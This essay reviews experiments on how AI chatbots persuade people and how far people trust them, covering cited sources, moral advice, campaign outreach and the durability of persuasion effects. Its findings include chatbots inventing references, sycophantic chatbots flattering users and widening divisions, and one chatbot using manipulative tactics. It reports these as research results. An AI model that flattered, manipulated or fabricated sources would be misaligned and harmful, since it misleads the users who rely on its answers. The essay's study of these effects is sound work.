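A source can reduce the expertise a person needs to check an AI's answer. If an answer about subletting includes a quotation and a link, a tenant can check whether the page supports it without knowing the law herself. She still can't be sure that the page is right or that it covers her kind of lease.

This benefit depends on the source being real and on someone opening it. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5% of the references were invented in research proposals drafted by a leading AI model without access to the literature. Chatbots that search the web should do much better, but Warren and colleagues note that a chatbot can link to a real page and still misrepresent what it says. Their interviewees said they valued sources, but some admitted they wouldn't always make the effort to read them.

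Sources can also reassure people who haven't read them. In the experiment, participants who saw screenshots with both source icons and wording about how far sources agreed rated the chatbot highest for helping them evaluate its answer. But the screenshots were static, so nobody could open a source to check whether it supported the answer. Some participants may have been imagining what they could do with working links.

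Warren and colleagues also review earlier trials of such aids. In one, by Kim and colleagues (2025), sources made people more confident in their own answers, and people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much in some cases. In another, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject correct ones. The evidence for improved discernment is therefore strongest for sources that people actually read, while the other aids mostly raised or lowered trust.

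### Moral advice

Researchers can't look up whether someone should forgive her brother, so they can't measure discernment on such questions in the usual way, but they can still test what people respond to. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research by Myers and Everett that found many people distrust moral advice from a machine, especially when the advice is utilitarian, meaning that it judges actions by their overall consequences.

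In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people ignore AI moral advice in practice. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. British participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote all the advice.

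In the first study, 189 people read one-sided advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and the supposed source made no clear difference. Yet people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, so their ratings didn't predict whose advice would influence them more.

The second study tested whether people are less influenced by a chatbot's advice if it has given them bad advice before. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot for advice on other problems, then read its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice on the other problems. When one participant asked about lazy teammates, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. All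 participants read the same sensible advice on the original dilemma.

| Chatbot's earlier advice | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

The bad record didn't detectably make the chatbot less persuasive. A small protective effect is possible, but a large one is very unlikely. Participants had noticed the bad advice and rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful chatbot. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but participants made little use of this one. In their defence, they could see that the final advice was coherent, and earlier bad advice doesn't make a sensible argument less sensible.

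The third study tested whether the argument itself persuaded people. All 663 participants first used the helpful version of the chatbot, which then recommended the selfish option with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. In the absurd condition, the chatbot claimed that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price. In the condition without reasons, it restated the dilemma in neutral terms to match the length of the other messages.

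The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, a backlash the researchers hadn't predicted. Adding good reasons did not make the recommendation significantly more persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, defer to the recommendation without being persuaded by the reasons.

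The evidence that people reject absurd advice is stronger than the evidence that good reasons add nothing. Going by the published averages, the advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, roughly 3 more than the bare recommendation. With this many participants, the true difference could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 7 points. The bare recommendation also reminded people that they could get $300 for the laptop, which is itself the main reason to break the promise.

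In a related experiment, Krügel and colleagues (2026) found no difference in persuasiveness between a simple recommendation and one with a short justification. The justified advice was also longer, so neither the reasons nor the extra length seems to have made it more persuasive. The experiment used a single life-and-death dilemma and a screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5, so it is weak evidence about long conversations with current models.

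The split between trust and influence may extend beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

Landes and colleagues' participants rejected plainly absurd advice but followed competent-sounding advice whichever option it recommended. If one option in the laptop dilemma is better, the chatbot moved one group towards it and the other group away from it.

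## What persuasion experiments cannot show

Because Landes and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read selfish or altruistic advice, they can be fairly sure that the advice caused the difference in participants' answers. An experiment has internal validity when such a causal conclusion is sound for the people who took part. It has external validity to the extent that the result also holds for other people, settings and outcomes, for example for a man who really has promised his uncle a laptop.

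Random assignment protects internal validity only while the groups stay comparable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees dropped out before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate was higher among those talking to a human. If the people who left were the easiest to persuade, the humans would look less persuasive than they were. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the AI was still more persuasive.

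Reanalyzing an experiment's data cannot show whether its results hold outside the experiment. A survey effect becomes influence in the world only if a persuader reaches people who are willing to listen, the change in their ratings reflects a real change in attitude, and that change lasts long enough to matter despite everything else they hear.

### Who would listen

Most persuasion experiments rely on forced exposure, whereas someone who gets a text message from a campaign can delete it unread. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, paid people about £12 an hour to take part and did not let them end a conversation before the second turn.

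Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons how they would feel about being contacted. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, using either a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a 7-point scale, with the American figure first and the British one second.

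| Judgement | AI instead of a human | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Outreach threatens her freedom | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Would avoid the campaign in future | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Thinks worse of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

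People judged outreach by AI more harshly on five of the six measures, but they were no less willing to take part in it. The confidence intervals rule out a fall in willingness of more than about 0.2 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness had little room to fall because it was already low, at 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK. That can't be the whole explanation, because persuasive intent did reduce willingness in the UK.

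The participants only read a description of the outreach, so their answers don't show how many would reply to a real message. They had also all agreed to take a paid survey. Still, the results suggest a drawback of campaign chatbots that persuasion experiments don't measure. A campaign might persuade some of the people who talk to its chatbot but lose the trust of a larger number who only hear that it uses one.

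There is a little evidence about which chatbots people prefer when they can choose. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. One was sycophantic (it tended to agree with users and flatter them), one was neutral and one challenged users. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A chatbot that argues against people's views, as most chatbots in persuasion experiments do, may therefore struggle to keep their attention.

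People who choose to talk to an AI may also respond to it differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people whether they wanted support from an AI or a human, then gave some of them the one they hadn't picked. In the final sample, 284 of 457 people had asked for the AI. The AI was better only for people who had chosen it. Nobody seems to have run the same test with persuasion.

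If persuasion works this way, forced exposure could make each conversation look less effective than it would be in practice. Suppose a fifth of people would willingly talk to a campaign's chatbot, and that talking to it would move them by 20 points but everyone else by only 10. An experiment that makes everybody talk to it would find an average effect of 12 points. Outside the experiment, each conversation would have an effect of 20 points, but the average effect across the population would be only 4 points because most people would never talk to the chatbot.

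### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. These conversations avoid the problem of forced exposure, but usually nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies to support the claim that such conversations can still shift political views: *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024) and *How AI Chatbots Shape Political Attitudes When They Are Not Prompted to Persuade* (Yousefi and Madsen, 2026).

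*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. Most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, which could nudge many users in the same direction. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic. The paper cites research finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation, and that users trust and prefer these chatbots.

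The usual measure of persuasion, the average shift towards one side, could miss the effects of sycophancy entirely. Suppose that 100 people rate a policy at 30 and another 100 at 70. If a sycophantic chatbot moves everyone 10 points further in the direction they already lean, the two groups end at 20 and 80. The average is still 50, so this measure would show no effect, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 60.

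*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a design better suited to studying ordinary influence. Each participant makes ten decisions: some without any conversation, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they are leaning toward. Comparing the first two conditions shows how a chatbot affects people's decisions when it has no position to promote.

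### What a changed rating means

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what an experiment is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. A participant who has just spent 14 minutes hearing the case for a policy can easily guess which way the researchers expect her second rating of it to move, and she may move it a little that way out of politeness.

Researchers can make an experiment's purpose harder to guess. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), which studied how political arguments with an AI affect feelings about opponents, told participants that they were contributing diverse opinions for AI training. Researchers can also measure actions such as donating, because participants then have to give up money to be polite, though only pennies in most of these experiments.

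Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the effects on attitudes were still detectable months later, which is hard to explain if people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument, but it covers only the part of the effect that lasted, less than 2 of the original 13 points. The rest could have been a real change of mind that faded, or polite answers that people no longer felt obliged to give. The AI's lead over human persuaders is less open to this objection, because people in both groups could guess the purpose equally well.

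The measured effect also depends on the control group. Suppose that, compared with a chat about cats, a persuasive chatbot moves people by 13 points and a leaflet making the same case moves them by 10. If the control group read the leaflet instead, the chatbot's effect would be only 3 points. The 13-point figure is useful to someone studying what the conversation does, and the 3-point figure to a campaign deciding whether to replace its leaflets.

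Researchers have used very different controls. Chen and colleagues showed people an unrelated video or a blank page. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* used a writing task that participants found almost as mentally demanding as the AI conversation (6.4 versus 7.0 on a 9-point scale). Akbulut and colleagues used information cards, which were closer to the leaflet.

A rating scale can also hide effects. Lin and colleagues asked American voters how likely they were to vote, before and after a conversation with an AI. At least half of each candidate's supporters answered 100 out of 100 before the conversation, so their answers could not rise. Among Harris supporters who started lower, the pro-Harris AI raised the answer by 5.2 points more than the pro-Trump AI did. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.5 points.

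Researchers often convert results to standard deviations to compare studies, which creates a further problem for claims about salience. A 5-point shift is a quarter of a standard deviation if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20, but only a sixth if it is 30. Views on polarised topics are more spread out, so the same shift looks smaller there. A reader who compares only the standardised figures could mistake the smaller number for resistance to persuasion.

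### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their persuadees to answer again. Of the persuadees in the three studies of attitudes, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table shows the effects for these people, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
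|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

People who had talked to the AI were about as likely to come back as people who had talked to a human, so differences in who came back probably don't explain the AI's remaining lead.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before seeing the data. That left them more freedom to pick an analysis that happened to give a clear result. The concern is limited because they reused the models they had preregistered for the original experiments and changed only the outcome, but the lower end of the interval is still close to zero.

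The effect on donations didn't detectably last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, persuadees received another £1 and again decided how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. Straight after the conversations, the difference had been 14.7p. The second decision wasn't an exact repeat of the first, because some people may have felt they had already done their share.

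Fading matters less for decisions that people make only once. A donor who gave money in May can't take it back if she feels less generous in September. A chatbot that reaches someone the day before an election needs its effect to last only a day, so a campaign would care more about the 12.9 points than the later 1.9. The later figure is more useful for beliefs that guide someone's behaviour for years.

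Earlier studies followed up with participants sooner: the *Science* study after one month, and the first study of AI and conspiracy beliefs, which reported a durable reduction, after two. None of these studies measured the same people often enough to show whether the effects fade mostly in the first week or over several months.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. For each additional point that participants' preference between the candidates had shifted immediately after the conversation, it was on average about 0.34 points further from its starting point at the follow-up. The researchers interpret this as a sign that about a third of the effect lasted.

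That method can show persistence where there is none. Someone who accidentally gives too low a first rating will probably give higher ratings after the conversation and a month later, even if the chatbot did nothing. Suppose that people's true views have a standard deviation of 30 and never change, and that each rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The researchers' regression, which controls for the first rating, would still give a slope of 0.47, although nobody had been persuaded. The researchers tested the method on simulated data, but they added random error only to the follow-up rating.

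Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. By that measure, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, or roughly 0.75 of the original 2.9 points, and this remainder was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a modest lasting effect or with none, and the experiment was too small to distinguish between them because even the original effect was small.

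### From one conversation to a population

Some simple arithmetic connects the durability results to public opinion. Suppose that 10% of a population has one conversation like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and that the AI argues for the same side every time. The average attitude across the population shifts by

0.10 × 12.9 = 1.29 points

immediately, and by

0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

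after 5 to 10 months. The interval around the later effect implies a shift of between 0.04 and 0.33 points. All of this is before any opposing persuasion, and it assumes that people who talk to the AI don't influence anyone else.

A message's total effect depends as much on the share of people it reaches as on how much it persuades each of them. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused too much on persuasiveness. Some digital content reaches a few hundred people and some reaches millions, but the most persuasive messages are seldom thousands of times as persuasive as the weakest.

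AI makes the persuader's side of a conversation very cheap, but it doesn't give people more time to listen. In a country with 50 million adults, reaching 10% of them would take 5 million conversations of about 14 minutes each. Paying people for that time at the rate used in the experiments would cost £14 million, and a campaign that didn't pay would have to give them another reason to stay.

The arithmetic also holds only if the conversation adds to what people would otherwise have heard. If the AI replaces a human canvasser, its net effect is only how much more it persuades people than the canvasser would have. Based on the figures for all human persuaders in the follow-up, the population would then shift by 0.56 points immediately and 0.15 later. If the conversation replaces an hour of watching misleading videos, people's views might become more accurate.

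### Opponents and repeated conversations

In most persuasion experiments, each participant hears one side from one persuader, but in an election both sides can use AI. In the Canadian experiment, the two AIs moved people by 4.6 and 5.2 points in opposite directions. If everyone had talked to both and the effects had added up, the net shift would have been 0.6 points. But we don't know whether they would add up. The second conversation might matter more because it is fresher in people's minds, or the side with better evidence might gain when people can compare both cases.

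The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories come closest to testing persuasion against opposition. In them, a corrective conversation more than reversed the first chatbot's effect. An opposing campaign can seldom respond that quickly or know so exactly what to rebut.

Competition could also shift influence from campaigns to AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use the same few models, the companies that build them can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

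Repeated conversations could make the total effect much larger or hardly change it. Suppose someone has five conversations with an AI about the same policy, and each leaves a lasting effect of 1.9 points. She ends up 9.5 points from where she started if the effects accumulate, but only 1.9 points away if each conversation merely restores what had faded since the last one. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuadees took part several times, but within each study they discussed a different issue every time, so the data don't show whether effects accumulate. The researchers name this question as a priority for future work.

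Research on other kinds of message shows that repetition can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly read messages about climate change. With repetition, people who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to understand and became more likely to support action, while those who were ill disposed towards it found them more tiring and became less likely to support action. A chatbot might avoid some of this fatigue by varying its arguments.

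### Why nobody can test the highest stakes

Researchers may not run experiments in which a chatbot tries to talk people out of their medication or their savings. Akbulut and colleagues kept their stakes low for this reason, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. They treat small effects under mild conditions as a sign of possible larger risks. That is reasonable as a warning, but it assumes that people who are easy to influence when a dollar is at stake are also easy to influence when their health is.

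Researchers could ethically study high-stakes persuasion when the advice is good, for example by testing whether a chatbot persuades smokers to quit or patients to take a medicine they need. Such an experiment would show whether people act on a chatbot's advice when a lot depends on it. It wouldn't show how well they resist bad advice, because people who check the advice in the experiment should find no reason to reject it.

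Researchers studying harmful persuasion have to use substitutes for real harm. Small real payments seldom make it worthwhile for participants to check claims carefully. A lottery for a large prize helps, but losing the chance to win money is still different from losing a home.

Hypothetical choices can involve any sum, but someone who imagines losing £50,000 has no more reason to spend an afternoon checking an argument than someone who imagines losing £5. Participants' answers may show which arguments they find appealing, but not how hard they would look for flaws in them if the money were real.

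Researchers can also have a language model play the person being persuaded, which is inexpensive and can't hurt anyone. Akbulut and colleagues tried this and found that their chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the two behaved differently in conversation. The simulation therefore misrepresented even the persuader's behavior. A model playing the persuadee also has no savings to protect, and researchers can't check whether it imitates people in high-stakes situations correctly, because they don't have results from real people in those situations. Simulations are more useful for finding tactics worth testing on people.

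Natural experiments avoid the ethical problem because researchers don't cause the exposure. For example, a company might release a chatbot in one region several months before another, for reasons unrelated to politics, and researchers could compare how opinion changed in the two. But the effects may be too small for surveys to detect. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need to survey about 8,500 people in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.29 points. For a shift of 0.19 points, they would need about 390,000 in each. Natural experiments are more promising for outcomes that leave complete records, such as pension transfers or prescriptions.

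Records of real conversations include people who have a lot to lose and who weren't paid to listen. These records show what people ask and sometimes whether they object to the answer, as in Biswas and Lin's analysis, but they rarely show what people did next. People who ask a chatbot about a risky investment may also already be keener on it than people who don't, so without random assignment it is hard to separate the chatbot's influence from the reasons they asked.

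Campaigns could provide better evidence on political persuasion. Some reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign that planned to do this anyway could contact a random half of its list, and researchers could survey everyone on the list, including people who ignored the message. If 5% of those contacted had a full conversation and it moved them by 12.9 points, the average effect of being contacted would be about 0.65 points. This average would account for the difficulty of getting people to listen, which laboratory results leave out. Kalla and Broockman found that human campaigning has little effect in general elections, so it would be unwise to assume that AI campaigning has a large one.

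### Other people and newer models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants. On average, the models' advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which would be half a point on a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25.

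Results differed widely between the studies behind this average. About 76% of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance, according to I², a standard measure of heterogeneity. The model did better than people in some studies and worse in others, so an average of zero is a poor prediction for any particular chatbot in any particular setting.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic and the format (a conversation or a single message) explained why results differed between studies. No single factor explained the differences reliably. Together, the three seemed to account for 82% of the variation, with conversations more persuasive than single messages. But the researchers fitted six numbers to 12 estimates, so a close fit could easily occur by chance, and they warn that the analysis may be overfitted. In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5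 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

Some studies measured changes in attitude or whether people followed advice, while others asked how effective a message seemed, which can overstate how much it changes people's minds.

All the participants came from online panels, mostly in the United States. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about people who don't take online surveys, or about most of the world's population. Akbulut and colleagues' results from India suggest that this gap may matter.

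Hölbling and colleagues' evidence was also old by the time they published it in December 2025. They searched for studies up to May 2025, and five of their 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hackenburg and colleagues had started their contest that October with much newer models, and they later found that AI was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people. The two results are compatible, because the later experiments used better models, longer conversations and instructions that earlier research had found effective.

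New models will not necessarily be more persuasive in practice. Developers can train a model to refuse, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. People may also become warier with experience. A result from one generation of models is best read as a measurement of those models with the instructions they were given, and researchers have to repeat the experiment when either changes.

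### Which way the limits push

Several features of these experiments probably inflate the effects. Participants were paid for their attention, and most gave their second rating within minutes, before they could hear a reply from the other side. The choice of topics can also inflate the effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* took 60 policy positions from a pool of 688, favouring those on which AI had been most persuasive in the *Science* study. This suited its aim of testing whether disclosure weakens persuasion that would otherwise succeed, but its effects shouldn't be treated as typical of policies in general. The debaters in the contest with AI also picked issues they expected to argue well.

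Experiments may also overstate persuasive effects because many don't tell participants what the chatbot is trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions beforehand, and disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The earlier experiments on savings and shopping found little benefit from disclosure, so the size of this bias probably depends on how much the disclosure reveals.

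Other limits of these experiments could hide larger effects. The persuaders were strangers with a few minutes and one attempt. A chatbot that someone has consulted every day for a year has far more information about that person, and may have earned their trust by being right about many other things. Friends' messages can be unusually effective for similar reasons, according to research on voter turnout that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. An experiment with a new chatbot can't reproduce that relationship. Ethical rules also prevent experiments from including the most damaging forms of manipulation.

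Restricting experiments to text could understate or overstate how persuasive chatbots are compared with people. A voice might make a chatbot more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that large studies have found only small advantages for video over text in political messages. Speech would also free human persuaders from the limits of typing.

These biases apply to different situations, so they don't cancel out. Experiments make participants pay attention and measure the effects immediately, which mostly leads people to overestimate how well a campaign's chatbot could persuade strangers who would rather ignore it. They also lack repeated conversations and established trust, and this could lead people to underestimate the influence of a chatbot that users already consult about their money or health.
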